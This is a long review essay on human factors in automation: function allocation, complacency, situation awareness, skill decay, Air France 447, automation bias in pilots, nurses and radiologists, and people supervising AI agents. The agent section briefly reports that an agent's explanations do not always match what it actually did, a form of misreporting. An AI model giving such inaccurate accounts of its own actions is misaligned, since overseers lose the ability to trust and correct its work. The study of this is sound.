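In *Why the Fitts list has persisted throughout the history of function allocation*, De Winter and Dodou (2011) defend the list as a scientific theory about which tasks engineers automate, not as instructions for engineers. By that standard it does well, because it is simple and applies to many fields. Machines usually take over the routine work while people keep diagnosis and planning.

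They also point out that the 1951 report anticipated many of the later criticisms. It urged "great caution" about assuming that people could monitor complex machines and take over after a breakdown, and warned that pilots who relied too much on an autopilot could lose their skill at flying by hand. Fitts defended the list less than they do, and in 1962 he called the effort "trivial and somewhat misleading".

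The defense doesn't really answer Dekker and Woods's criticism, because a theory can predict what engineers will automate without showing that they should. It also explains little about what happens to the operator afterward. But de Winter and Dodou fairly complain that theories of cooperation don't specify whether an engineer should automate a particular task. Someone still has to divide the work, and the list can serve as a first draft as long as the designer then works out what new tasks the division creates.

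Engineers are still looking for a better way to divide tasks between people and machines. *Function Allocation* (2025), a review from Idaho National Laboratory, aims to find techniques that give designers more than descriptions of who does what.

### The case for leftover allocation

Giving routine work back to people would keep them in practice, but it would also bring back their routine mistakes. In the example of 1,000 cases a year, if the aid gets 1 per cent of the 980 routine cases wrong and a person gets 3 per cent wrong, doing them all by hand adds about 20 errors a year. If the practice also raises the operator's success rate on the 20 leftover cases from 50 to 80 per cent, it prevents six errors. In that case, giving people only the leftover cases produces fewer errors overall and saves the labor of handling the other 980.

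The figures are invented, but they show that the disagreement depends on how much harm errors in the leftover cases do. If such an error does more than about three times as much harm as a routine one, doing everything by hand becomes the safer choice. That is plausible in a cockpit, where the leftover cases include emergencies. A middle course, close to Bainbridge's idea of manual control for part of each shift, is to do some of the routine cases by hand. Doing 100 of them this way would add only two errors, so it would be worthwhile if the practice operators gained prevented more than two equally serious errors among the leftovers.

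Unforeseen events are a separate reason to keep a human operator. A second machine built to handle the cases the first one can't would have its own design envelope, and some events could still fall outside both. More general AI models may leave fewer such cases, but nobody has shown how to eliminate them.

People sometimes handle these events very well. In January 2009, US Airways Flight 1549 lost thrust in both engines after hitting a flock of geese over New York. The captain chose to land on the Hudson River rather than try to reach an airport, and everyone survived. Cummings points out that the computers helped by trimming the aircraft and calculating its best gliding speed. Unlike the Patriot crews, the captain could see the situation for himself, and he could do much more than accept or reject a machine's answer.

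## What happens to operators while the automation does the work?

After automation has been doing a task, a person is less able to detect a failure and take over. Researchers call this the out-of-the-loop problem. When geese hit Flight 1549, its crew had taken off less than two minutes earlier and were still flying the climb by hand, so they knew the aircraft's position, its speed and the control inputs they had just made. An operator who has spent three hours watching a computer do the work starts from a worse position.

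While the automation does the work, operators can decline in at least three ways, which develop at different speeds. Their attention can drift away from a steady system in about 20 minutes. Their understanding of the current situation can fade even if they keep watching. Their skills usually take months or years without practice to decay. These problems need different remedies. A loud alarm will bring back an operator's attention but won't show what the process has been doing for the past hour, and a good explanation of that won't help an operator who has forgotten how to fly by hand.

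### Attention and the steady machine

*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) reports the classic experiment on attention. Forty people flew a simulated flight on a personal computer in four 30-minute sessions. They had to keep a target centred and manage the fuel while an automated routine monitored the gauges for malfunctions and dealt with them. The routine missed some malfunctions, which the participants were supposed to catch.

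For some people, the automated routine consistently caught either 14 of every 16 malfunctions or 9 of every 16. For others, it switched between the two rates every ten minutes. The groups' performance diverged after about 20 minutes. People with a constant routine then caught about a third of the malfunctions it missed, while people with a changing one caught about four fifths.

Average reliability can't explain the gap. The changing routine caught 72 per cent of malfunctions overall, between the good and poor constant routines. People with the poor constant routine had the most missed malfunctions to find, and they also did badly. A plausible explanation is that people had no reason to revise their opinion of a constant routine, while changes in reliability kept prompting them to check.

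When monitoring was their only task, people caught failures very efficiently, whether or not the automation's reliability changed. They could evidently see the malfunctions, but in the full simulation they spent their attention on steering and fuel. Parasuraman and his co-authors called this complacency.

Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki objected in 2000 that missing a failure doesn't prove complacency. Suppose a gauge shows an uncorrected malfunction once every half hour and the operator checks it every ten seconds. The operator then makes 180 checks for each malfunction, and every check takes time from something else. An operator who checks less often may be dividing their attention sensibly and will still miss some malfunctions. To demonstrate complacency, an experimenter would have to show that operators checked less often than an ideal monitor would.

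This objection to the word is fair, but the failure goes unnoticed either way. The objection is also weaker for the original experiment, where the routine missed between two and seven malfunctions every ten minutes, so people had good reason to check. Failures in a modern cockpit or control room are so much rarer that even an ideal monitor would hardly ever check for them.

### Watching without understanding

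Situation awareness means perceiving what is happening, understanding it and anticipating what comes next. An operator can read every gauge correctly without understanding what the readings mean.

In 1995 Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris tested this with a navigation task in which people chose driving routes with the help of an expert system. They compared five levels of automation: the person chose alone, the system recommended a route, the system chose but needed the person's consent, the system chose unless the person vetoed it, or the system chose while the person watched. Then the system failed, and everyone had to choose without it. Endsley and Kiris recorded how long people took and what they chose, and asked them questions about the situation.

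People who had only watched the system were slower to decide once it was gone. They had taken in the basic facts about as well as those who had worked alone, but understood less well what they meant. The loss was smaller among people who had kept some control over the choice.

Endsley and Kiris thought the most likely cause was a shift from active to passive processing. People choosing a route come to understand the options by weighing distance against traffic, but they can skip that work when the automation gives them a finished route. This differs from complacency because the people watching the automation hadn't looked away, so telling them to pay more attention might not have helped much.

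Decisions took longer, but their quality did not clearly drop. A slow decision does little harm when someone is planning a drive, but it can be very harmful when an aircraft is losing height.

In a follow-up by Endsley and David Kaber, *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999), the effects of automation depended on which part of the task was automated. Thirty people worked on a fast-changing control task at various levels of automation, and the experimenters made the automation fail several times. Automating the actions helped most while everything worked, but people who no longer carried out the actions recovered worse after a failure. Automating the choice between options lowered people's workload and improved their situation awareness.

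So automation doesn't always reduce awareness. It can free people to think about the wider situation, as it seems to have done for the pilots in Bainbridge's review who planned in more depth with the autopilot on. How much awareness operators lose probably depends on whether the automated task was the one that kept them informed.

### Do skills decay?

Skill decay is harder to study because it takes much longer than a laboratory session. One approach is to test people who have worked with automation for years. In 2014, Stephen Casner and colleagues had 16 airline pilots fly a Boeing 747 simulator with varying amounts of automation. Most could still handle the controls and scan the instruments well, even if they rarely practiced. They had more trouble with mental tasks, such as keeping track of their position without a map display or recognizing that an instrument had failed. Nobody had tested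 these pilots before they got used to automation, so the study can't show how much skill they had lost.

The best-known recent evidence comes from medicine. In a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Software can now mark suspicious spots on the screen. The usual measure of a doctor's performance is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which they find at least one adenoma.

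Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced this software in late 2021. The centres used it on some days and not on others, so the same doctors kept doing some examinations without it. The researchers compared unaided examinations from the three months before the software arrived with those from the three months after. They left out the first 100 examinations at each centre after the change, to give the doctors time to adjust. All 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

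The unaided detection rate fell from 28.4 per cent of 795 examinations to 22.4 per cent of 648. At the old rate, the doctors would have found adenomas in about 184 of the later patients instead of 145. Adjusted for the patients' age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were 31 per cent lower (95 per cent confidence interval 11 to 47 per cent).

The study was observational, and other things changed at the same time. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of examinations in the study rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second. Budzyń and colleagues had no data on how long the doctors spent looking, so they couldn't check whether the doctors were rushing.

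In the later period, doctors using the software found adenomas in 25.3 per cent of examinations, a lower rate than they had achieved without it a few months earlier. The difference could be chance, or the software may have made up for only part of what the doctors had lost. Something about the later patients or the pace of work could also have lowered detection in general.

The rate fell most at the two centres where it had been highest at the start. Some of that drop would be expected if those centres had just had an unusually good three months. The number of advanced adenomas found per examination barely changed. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI at Queen Mary University of London, cautioned in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025) against concluding that AI alone caused the decline.

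Even if the software did cause the decline, "deskilling" may be the wrong name for it. These doctors had 27.6 years of experience on average and are unlikely to have forgotten how to spot an adenoma in three months. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that reliance on the software made them less motivated and less focused when it was off. That would be a problem of attention, which might go away much faster than a real loss of skill.

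A Norwegian trial gives some support to this reading. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without an aid, then with one, then without it again. Yuichi Mori also worked on the Polish study. The team counted examinations in which the doctor found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more, a measure that doesn't require a laboratory to identify the polyp.

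| Doctors | Before the aid | With the aid | After its removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The aid helped the inexperienced doctors while they had it. Once it was removed, neither group did significantly better or worse than before it was introduced. The experienced doctors' odds of finding a polyp after the removal were 0.93 times their odds before the aid (confidence interval 0.76 to 1.12). This result is consistent with a modest decline, though probably not one as large as the Polish estimate of 0.69.

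Pedersen and colleagues think timing may explain the difference. The Polish doctors were still using the software on other days, whereas the Norwegians had stopped using it, so any effect on them could have worn off. The experienced Norwegians may also never have relied on the aid, since it didn't raise their detection rate.

A Japanese study makes the timing explanation less convincing. Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025) followed a single centre for three years, with an aid in half of its examination rooms (*Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*). Unaided detection didn't decline, even though the aid remained in use in the other rooms. But gains from three years of practice could have hidden a loss of skill, and *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial on the study, notes that the team included developers of the aid.

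*Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI in clinical reasoning, calls the Polish result "an early signal", which seems about right. The result is a good reason to keep measuring what doctors can do unaided, but the later studies don't suggest that a few months with an aid will ruin an experienced doctor's skills.

### Air France Flight 447

On June 1, 2009, an Airbus A330 was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris at 35,000 feet with 228 people aboard. The captain had left the cockpit to rest, leaving two copilots in charge. Ice crystals then blocked the probes that measure airspeed. The speed readings became inconsistent, and the autopilot disconnected. The flight controls also switched to a backup mode called alternate law, which lacks the protection that normally keeps pilots from stalling the aircraft.

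According to AeroSafety World (2012), the Flight Safety Foundation's magazine, the aircraft went from cruising altitude to the ocean within four and a half minutes. Everyone aboard died. The fullest account is the *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012) by the BEA, the French accident investigation bureau.

The copilot in the right-hand seat took the controls within about a second. The aircraft was rolling, and he pulled the nose up while correcting the roll. Eleven seconds after the disconnection, the other copilot correctly said that they had lost the speed readings. He saw that they were climbing and told his colleague to go back down. But the nose stayed too high, and the aircraft climbed to about 38,000 feet, losing speed all the way. A stall warning began 46 seconds after the disconnection and sounded for 54 seconds, but neither pilot mentioned it.

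The left airspeed display was wrong for only 29 seconds, and the right one for about a minute at most. The instruments for pitch, altitude and vertical speed were working, so in principle the pilots had enough information to see that they were climbing steeply and then falling. A crew that has lost its airspeed readings can hold a suitable pitch and engine thrust until they come back.

But other signals were confusing. The aircraft did not display the angle at which its wings met the air, which determines whether they stall. The flight director, a pair of bars showing pilots where to steer, disappeared and came back several times, and at times it directed them to raise the nose. The computers also rejected the angle measurements when the indicated speed was below 60 knots, which silenced the stall warning while the aircraft was deeply stalled. When the pilot correctly lowered the nose, the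 speed rose enough for the warning to start again.

The captain came back about a minute and a half after the disconnection. By then the aircraft was near 35,000 feet again and falling at around 10,000 feet per minute, so he had less than three minutes to work out what was happening. He hadn't seen the climb or heard what the other two pilots said during it, and none of the three ever identified the stall.

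The pilots noticed at once that the automation had stopped, so complacency in that sense explains little of this. Afterward, surprise and the effort of controlling the roll seem to have left them little attention for the altitude or the stall warning. The larger problem was their awareness of the aircraft's state. The autopilot had been holding the aircraft level, so nobody had needed to keep a particular pitch and thrust in mind. When it disconnected, the crew had to work out what the aircraft was doing from instruments they had just learned not to trust.

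Skill also mattered, though "decay" may not be the right word, because the copilots may never have had the skill they needed. BEA found that neither had received training in flying the aircraft manually at high altitude or in dealing with unreliable airspeed there. Automation contributed indirectly, since airliners almost always cruise on autopilot and pilots get little chance to learn what flying by hand feels like in thin air.

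Ice had blocked the speed probes on other Airbus aircraft of this family, and the crews in the cases that investigators examined had kept control, so the handover could be managed. The probable causes that AIN's *BEA Releases Air France 447 Accident Final Report* (2012) quotes include the blocked probes and the crew's "inappropriate control inputs". A design can make a mistake much more likely without making it inevitable, and the copilots had very little time to correct theirs.

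### Does more automation make failures worse?

If taking work from operators also reduces their attention and understanding, more automation should improve results when it works and worsen them when it fails. Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues (2014), in *Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation*, looked for this pattern in 18 experiments. They ranked the systems in each experiment by degree of automation, which is higher when the automation handles later stages of a task and when it does more of the work within a stage.

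As the degree of automation rose, routine performance improved and workload tended to fall, but situation awareness and performance after the automation failed got worse. Christopher Wickens and his colleagues call this the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder. The harm seemed most likely when a system moved from analysing information to selecting the action.

More automation can still be the better choice despite this pattern. Suppose a more automated system saves $30 an hour in routine work but makes each failure cost $60,000 more. It is worth having as long as it fails less than once in 2,000 hours. An engineer needs to know the size of both effects and the failure rate, which is especially hard to estimate for conditions outside the design envelope.

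Kaber, who had worked with Endsley on the 1999 experiment, doubted that research on levels of automation was much use to designers, partly because individual experiments gave inconsistent results. Wickens (2017), in *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After*, replied that adjusting the trade-off model could meet some of these concerns. Jamieson and Skraaning, who study industrial control rooms, were more sceptical than Kaber and doubted that anyone could use experimental data to predict performance in a reasonably complex system. In their view, complex systems differ in kind from simple ones, so a finding from a simplified task may not carry over at all. They would rather study complex work directly and draw design principles from it.

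In an experiment reported in 2019, licensed operators worked in a realistic simulator of a nuclear plant. More automation did not produce the trade-off that the model predicts, in which routine performance improves but performance when the automation fails gets worse.

Wickens, Linda Onnasch and two colleagues replied in 2020 that this had not been a proper test. They thought the study used an unsuitable kind of automation and an inappropriate measure of situation awareness, and may have been too small to detect the effect. It also didn't measure routine performance, so it couldn't have shown the benefit side of the trade-off. They argued that the operators' own ratings did fit the lumberjack effect.

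The missing measure is a serious gap, and a null result from a small sample is weak evidence of no effect. But Jamieson and Skraaning have a good point about the other 18 experiments. A nuclear crew has years of training, written procedures and several people who can notice different things, any of which might reduce the drop in performance when the automation fails. Someone who has just learned a simulation on a laboratory computer has none of these. The trade-off is well supported for one person on a simplified task, but for a trained crew it is a reasonable suspicion that a designer should test on the actual system.

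### Supervising AI agents

An AI agent is a program, usually built on a large language model, that carries out many steps on its own, such as editing files, running code or sending messages. The person who gives it a job often has to supervise it too. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that "oversight degrades the overseer", meaning that supervising an agent weakens the abilities a person needs to supervise it.

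Many agents stop to ask for permission before they act. Users who face one request after another may stop reading them closely, which Mitchell and her co-authors call approval fatigue. If an agent makes 200 requests in a day, spending a minute on each takes three hours and 20 minutes. Spending ten seconds on each takes 33 minutes, but that is rarely enough time to work out what a command will do to a large program. Nearly all the requests are harmless, so the user also gets the kind of steady experience that made people worse at monitoring in the 1993 experiment.

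Agents also make it hard for operators to stay aware of the situation. An agent can produce plans, tool calls and explanations faster than anyone can read them, and its explanations don't always match what it did. Studies reviewed by Mitchell and colleagues found that experienced programmers took shortcuts, such as assuming that an agent would follow its stated plan or that code was correct if it passed its tests. Some became so distant from the code that they struggled to fix simple problems.

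Their paper is a position paper, and its evidence is uneven. Some comes from programmers' accounts of their own work, and some from research on quite different tasks, such as writing essays. Vu, Haase and colleagues (2025) faced a similar difficulty in *Towards a Theory on Process Automation Effects*, which reviews 52 human-factors papers for lessons about office work. Most of that research concerns physical control tasks, often in emergencies, but they think some findings transfer, including the risk that staff lose their knowledge of a process they no longer carry out.

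Unlike the crew of Flight 447, a programmer supervising an agent can usually pause it and spend an hour reading what it has done. Lost awareness is then mainly an expense, since someone has to pay for that hour. It is more dangerous if the agent has already done something irreversible, such as deleting data or sending money.

Mitchell et al. also describe a risk that has no real counterpart in a cockpit. Developers commonly train language models on human feedback. If that feedback includes approvals from tired users, careless supervision could shape the behavior of later models, which other tired users would then supervise.

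Whether people keep checking depends partly on what they gain from it. In Tuck School of Business' *When AI Leads to Skill Decay*, a podcast interview, Rob Shumsky and Alva Taylor describe a mathematical model they developed with James Siderius. A firm wants its workers to check an AI's output, but the workers bear only part of the loss when an error gets through. People check a plainly bad AI because they know they have to, and checking a perfect one doesn't matter. The problem arises between these extremes, when the AI is right often enough that workers are tempted to pass its work along unchecked.

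In a simplified version of the model, suppose that checking an answer costs a worker $2 worth of effort and catches 80 per cent of errors. If the AI is wrong 10 per cent of the time, checking is worthwhile to the worker only if an error that gets through would cost them personally more than $25. If the AI improves and is wrong only 2 per cent of the time, that threshold rises to $125. The firm therefore needs stronger incentives to keep people checking a better AI. In the full model, this effect can be large enough that an improvement in the AI lowers the firm's profits.

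Skill decay makes the problem worse over time. In the same example, a worker who has lost practice and now catches only 40 per cent of errors would need to have $250 at stake. Shumsky and Taylor expect skills to decay faster in complex work, where expertise takes years to build. For such work, the model often predicts a split between firms that keep fully engaged experts and firms that rely on the AI and have hardly any expertise left. The model also implies that making lost skills easier to relearn can reduce vigilance, because people expect they can catch up later.

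These results follow from the model's assumptions, not from observations of real firms. The assumption about incentives also doesn't fit everyone. For example, a journalist who publishes an AI's mistake under their own name suffers much of the consequences, so they have good reason to check. But there is some evidence that better AI leads to less effort. HBS AI Institute's *Is AI Making Your Team Lazy?* describes a field experiment in which Fabrizio Dell'Acqua gave recruiters AI assistance of differing quality. Recruiters with the better AI put in less effort and judged job applications less accurately than those with the weaker one.

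Beginners face a different risk, since they have no skill to lose yet. Mitchell and her co-authors worry that people who learn a job using an agent may never develop the expertise to supervise it. The Norwegian trial is slightly reassuring because its seven inexperienced doctors were no worse without the aid after months of using it. But they had still moved the camera and searched every bowel themselves, while the software only pointed things out. A junior programmer who asks an agent to write the whole program gets much less practice than those doctors did.

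## Do people notice when the aid's advice is wrong?

An operator can be alert, well informed and practiced and still accept a bad recommendation. Automation bias means following an aid's wrong advice, or missing a problem because the aid did not flag it. Researchers must know which advice is wrong to measure this bias, so they usually choose the cases in advance or make up the aid's answers. This makes comparisons clean, but participants see wrong advice far more often than most people do at work.

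### A route between two storms

In the early 1990s, Charles Layton, Philip Smith and Elaine McCoy built a flight planner that treated weather forecasts as certain, and asked 30 airline pilots to use it. Their paper, *Design of a cooperative problem-solving system for en-route flight planning*, compares three versions of the program, each used by ten of the pilots. All three showed the current weather and a forecast for an hour ahead, and calculated the fuel and flying time for any route.

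In the sketching version, pilots drew their own routes by clicking on a series of waypoints. The request version also let them set limits on turbulence and rain, and the program would find the shortest route within those limits. The automatic version had both tools, but it also displayed a route, unprompted, as soon as it detected bad weather ahead. That route avoided all the turbulence and rain in the forecast.

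Every pilot worked through the same four flights. The researchers designed the third, from Cheyenne to San Antonio, to expose the program's brittleness. Thunderstorms were scattered along the way, some too tall to fly over. The program suggested an eastern route between two severe storms that could grow and merge. That route was clear if the forecast was exactly right, but summer storms in Texas are volatile. A western route was better, and the program would find it if a pilot accepted light turbulence and rain.

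| Version | Chose the poor eastern route | Worked out routes in more than one direction |
|---|---|---|
| Sketching | 1 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
| Request | 3 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| Automatic | 4 of 10 | 9 of 10 |

The number of poor choices rises with the amount of automation, but the groups are so small that the difference could be due to chance. If five of 20 pilots would have chosen the eastern route whichever version they had, splitting the 20 at random into two groups of ten would put at least four of those five in the same group about 30 per cent of the time. The paper's closing remark that a design can induce 40 per cent of pilots to select a poor plan is too strong, since one pilot chose the same route with no suggestion.

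Nine of the ten pilots with the automatic version worked out an alternative in another direction, so they weren't accepting the suggestion blindly. Several produced the western route but rejected it because the forecast had moderate turbulence in the route's last third. They then went back to the eastern route without asking what would happen if the forecast there was wrong. One said afterwards that he would prefer to go west.

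The sketching pilot who went east made a different mistake. He chose one waypoint at a time, each time moving away from the nearest storm, and never compared the two routes as a whole. He also preferred the western route when the researchers talked to him afterwards.

### Why "overreliance" explains so little

Layton and colleagues call "overreliant" and "overtrusting" "rather shallow labels" for pilots with the automatic version, because the labels don't explain how a design changes what people think about. Their first case, a flight from Portland to Northbrook, Illinois, gives a better explanation of the pilots' behavior.

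All 30 pilots chose to fly north around a line of storms. Of the 20 whose program could find a route, 18 took the one it recommended, which passed fairly close to the storms. Only two of the ten sketching pilots chose that route, and six stayed farther north. Unlike the result from the Texas flight, this difference is too large to attribute to chance.

Pilots sketching a northern route had to decide at one waypoint whether to turn toward the destination or carry on past the storms. To decide, they had to zoom in on the map, where they could see how close the shorter leg ran to the bad weather. They then began to wonder whether the storms might move. One said, "Let's take a look at how much further north we could go." Most pilots with a ready-made route looked at it on a map of the whole country, where it seemed to clear the storms, and they had no reason to zoom in.

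All of the northern routes were reasonable, so the extra caution made no practical difference on this flight. But the explanation could help designers. Telling pilots to trust the program less wouldn't show them how close the route came to the storm. A program that displayed the best route on each side of the weather, or alerted pilots when a route ran close to a developing storm, might prompt them to check the distance. Layton and his co-authors suggested both features but hadn't tested either, and they warned that pilots might fixate on the options the program offered.

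The researchers missed the same thing as the pilots. They expected the program to discourage people from thinking about uncertain forecasts, but didn't realise this would matter in the Portland case until they saw the results.

Sketching also had drawbacks. On a flight from Oakland to Joliet, pilots had a tailwind if they went north of the storms and a headwind if they went south. Four of the ten sketching pilots went south, which used about 3 per cent more fuel and took eight minutes longer. Three sketching pilots had never opened the wind map. With the program's help, 19 of 20 pilots went north. On the Texas flight, one sketching pilot flew around the entire storm system and used 24 per cent more fuel than the western route needed.

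The fourth case had no clear right answer. Going north of an isolated storm near Dallas saved about 2 per cent of the fuel, but the storm was drifting that way. Ten pilots accepted the extra fuel use for the safer southern route, and the version of the program they used made no clear difference to that choice. Scoring every departure from the program's advice as good judgment, or every one as a mistake, would therefore misread this case.

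### Does it help to think first?

*Brittleness in the Design of Cooperative Problem-Solving Systems* (Smith, 1997) reported on the 30 pilots together with 27 airline dispatchers. It concludes that a suggestion that arrives early, while a person is still evaluating the problem, can strongly influence them, affecting both how they see the situation and how they compare the options. A poor suggestion may therefore give them a distorted picture from the start.

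One possible remedy is to withhold the suggestion until the person has tried to solve the problem. Critiquing goes further by having the computer check the person's solution. In *Weasel*, Hayes, Larson and Ravinder tested the simpler remedy, withholding the suggestion, on military planning. Their program listed the ways an enemy might deploy its forces, given assumptions about its strength and habits. Eighteen members of the US armed forces drew up lists for three scenarios, and two evaluators with Army experience scored the results.

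In one scenario, the program's list left out every deployment in which the enemy covered all the approaches. The quality of people's lists didn't fall when they used the program, even though its list scored very badly. But some people copied the omission. The paper gives their number as three in one place and five in others. One person working by hand made the same mistake. Three of the five were experts, and the study had only five experts.

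Thinking first did not seem to protect them. Four of the five had drawn up their own lists before seeing the program's. Two of the three procedures in the experiment worked in that order, so chance alone would put three or four of the five in that group. With so few people, the study can't rule out a benefit.

Hayes and colleagues think the type of error matters. A person who sees an incomplete list can still add to it, and its entries may be useful. The flight planner, by contrast, offered a single route that was risky from start to finish. People may also find it easier to notice a bad item than a missing one. If so, an incomplete list could be safer on average and still mislead the people who trust it most.

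### Nurses and misleading predictions

The flight planner was brittle in only one of four cases. An experiment that showed the effects of good and bad advice more clearly would need many more people and a wider range of advice. Dane Morey, Mike Rayo and David Woods describe such an experiment in *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (AI Frontiers, 2025). They call their method joint activity testing.

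About 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses each reviewed ten historical cases from intensive care. They rated their concern about each patient from 1 to 10. The team compared four conditions:

- The nurses worked without AI.
- They saw a predicted percentage chance that the patient would need emergency attention.
- They saw the patient's vital signs with notes that highlighted the relevant data.
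- They saw both the prediction and the notes.

Nurses did 53 to 67 per cent better with the most accurate AI predictions than without AI, and 96 to 120 per cent worse with the most misleading ones. These percentages measure changes in nurses' concern about patients, not in the number of correct answers. They are relative to the gap in concern between emergency and non-emergency patients when nurses work alone, so a fall can exceed 100 per cent.

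Suppose that nurses without AI rate their concern at an average of 7 for emergency patients and 4 for other patients, a gap of three points. If a misleading prediction lowers their concern about an emergency patient from 7 to 4, that is a fall of 100 per cent of the gap, and they are no more worried about this patient than about a typical non-emergency patient. A fall of 120 per cent would take the rating to 3.4, so they would be less worried about the emergency patient than about a typical non-emergency one. An improvement of 60 per cent would raise the rating from 7 to 8.8.

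The notes made little difference when nurses also had a prediction. On their own, they had an effect similar to the prediction's but weaker, helping when the AI was right and hurting when it was wrong. Ohio State University's *Data Science Spotlight* (2025), a summary from two of the researchers' own university, says that explanations did not consistently offset the harm from poor advice. An accurate note about a normal temperature can still draw a nurse's attention away from a rising heart rate.

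Nurses and the algorithm seemed to have complementary strengths when the team looked at each alone, and the algorithm struggled with some cases that nurses found easy. But its misleading predictions led nurses to misjudge those same patients rather than correct the algorithm. The researchers say that nurses didn't reliably recognise whether a prediction was right. They don't think the nurses were being lazy or deliberately deferring to the AI, though ratings of concern are limited evidence of what the nurses were thinking.

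Most of the participants were students, and a nurse on a ward can look at the patient instead of relying on a record. The main figures also come from the two extremes of the AI's performance and don't show how often each would occur. If an aid gave its best advice nine times out of ten, for a gain of 60 per cent, and its worst advice once, for a loss of 108 per cent, the average would still be a gain of about 43 per cent. Someone who saw only that average would not know that one patient in ten was getting much worse care.

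### Giving up a right answer

Medical images are convenient for this research because specialists can agree on the correct answers in advance. *Augmentation or erosion?* reviews an influential 2023 study by Thomas Dratsch and colleagues, in which 27 radiologists used the standard scale to rate how suspicious 50 mammograms looked. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating. The radiologists thought the suggestions came from a new AI system, but the researchers had chosen them. The first ten were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

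The least experienced radiologists rated about 80 per cent of the images correctly when the aid's suggestion was right, but only 20 per cent when it was wrong. For the most experienced group, accuracy fell from 82 per cent to 46 per cent. These figures don't show how many images the radiologists would have rated correctly with no advice. The aid was also wrong in 12 cases out of 40, far more often than a system in clinical use would be.

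In *Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support*, Hedman, Kosuta and colleagues (2025) showed 259 Swedish doctors and medical students 21 photographs of children's eardrums and asked whether each ear was normal, was acutely infected or had fluid behind the eardrum. Participants first answered without any advice. They then saw the same photographs in a new order, with made-up probabilities presented as an AI's. These favoured the right diagnosis for 18 photographs and a wrong one for three.

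Overall accuracy rose from 64 to 75 per cent. On the 18 pictures with correct advice it rose from 67 to 83 per cent, and on the three with wrong advice it fell from 41 to 25 per cent. Those three were evidently hard to begin with. Wrong advice on an easy picture might reduce accuracy less because people would be surer of their own answer.

In 322 instances, people had the right diagnosis before they saw wrong advice, and they ended up with a wrong answer in 174 of them (54%). In another 1,530 instances, people started with a wrong diagnosis and then saw right advice. They corrected themselves in 784 of those (51%).

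So people deferred to the aid about as readily when it was wrong as when it was right. The share who accepted right advice may be too low, because the counts imply a final accuracy of 70 per cent, not the 75 per cent that the paper reports. But even if all the missing correct answers came from people who accepted right advice, the share would rise only to about two thirds.

The study had no group that saw the pictures twice without advice, so we can't tell how much of the change came from the aid. Some people would have changed their minds on a second look anyway, and some may have improved with practice.

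People can also miss problems that an aid fails to flag. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an eye-tracking experiment in which ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service examined 60 sets of images with and without AI prompts. Of the cancers that the AI missed, the typical reader caught 71 per cent when working alone but only 39 per cent with the AI. Wrong prompts also changed where the readers looked. The study was small and deliberately included many AI errors, but it suggests that readers treat the lack of a prompt as evidence that there is nothing to find.

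### Experience and training

Experienced people usually do better when the aid is wrong, but this may be because they knew more to begin with. On the three Swedish pictures with wrong advice, doctors with at least 11 years' experience fell from 56 to 36 per cent correct, and medical students fell from 35 to 17 per cent. Both groups lost a similar number of percentage points, so the doctors stayed about as far ahead as before.

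One measure used by Hedman and colleagues does show some resistance to wrong advice among the experienced doctors. When the advice was wrong, they gave up about nine right answers for every ten they kept, while doctors with no more than five years' experience gave up about 12. The difference is real, but hardly large enough to make experience a dependable safeguard.

A study of autism diagnosis appears to show a far larger difference, but the difference rests on only ten decisions. Leroy, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, had 21 clinicians review children's records, some with a program that marked relevant behaviour and suggested a diagnosis. When the program was wrong, fully trained clinicians were still right 67 per cent of the time, and trainees were never right. Those percentages work out to four correct decisions out of six for the trained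 clinicians and none out of four for the trainees, so two different decisions could have removed most of the difference.

Both groups remained confident when the program was wrong. This is a problem in a hospital, because junior doctors are more likely to ask for a second opinion when they are unsure. In the Swedish study, by contrast, confidence rose slightly when the advice was right and stayed the same when it was wrong. People may have sensed that the pictures with wrong advice were difficult, but not strongly enough to keep their own answers.

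Teaching people about AI might help them notice wrong advice, but a short course is unlikely to be enough. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports a trial with 44 physicians who had all completed 20 hours of training in how AI works and where it fails. They worked on six written cases and could consult a language model. The researchers planted serious errors in the model's answers to three of the cases for a randomly chosen group, and that group reasoned less accurately than the rest. Since everyone had taken the course, the trial can't show whether they would have done worse without it.

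### Advice from a language model

A language model can give reasons for its advice and answer questions about it. This gives a doctor more to check, but also more opportunities to be persuaded by something false. The errors in the 44-physician trial were deliberate, so the trial can't show how often a real model would mislead people in this way.

*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) studied a model's own errors. Thirteen Spanish family doctors held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients, all with hard-to-diagnose conditions. The assistant was built on GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, which are well behind the best models of 2026. It listened to the conversations and, in a random selection of them, displayed possible diagnoses and questions to ask.

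The doctors could submit up to three diagnoses. After adjustment for differences between doctors and cases, one of them was correct in 75 per cent of consultations with the assistant and 62 per cent without it. The doctors without it also had no reference books or websites, so the gain over an ordinary consultation might be smaller.

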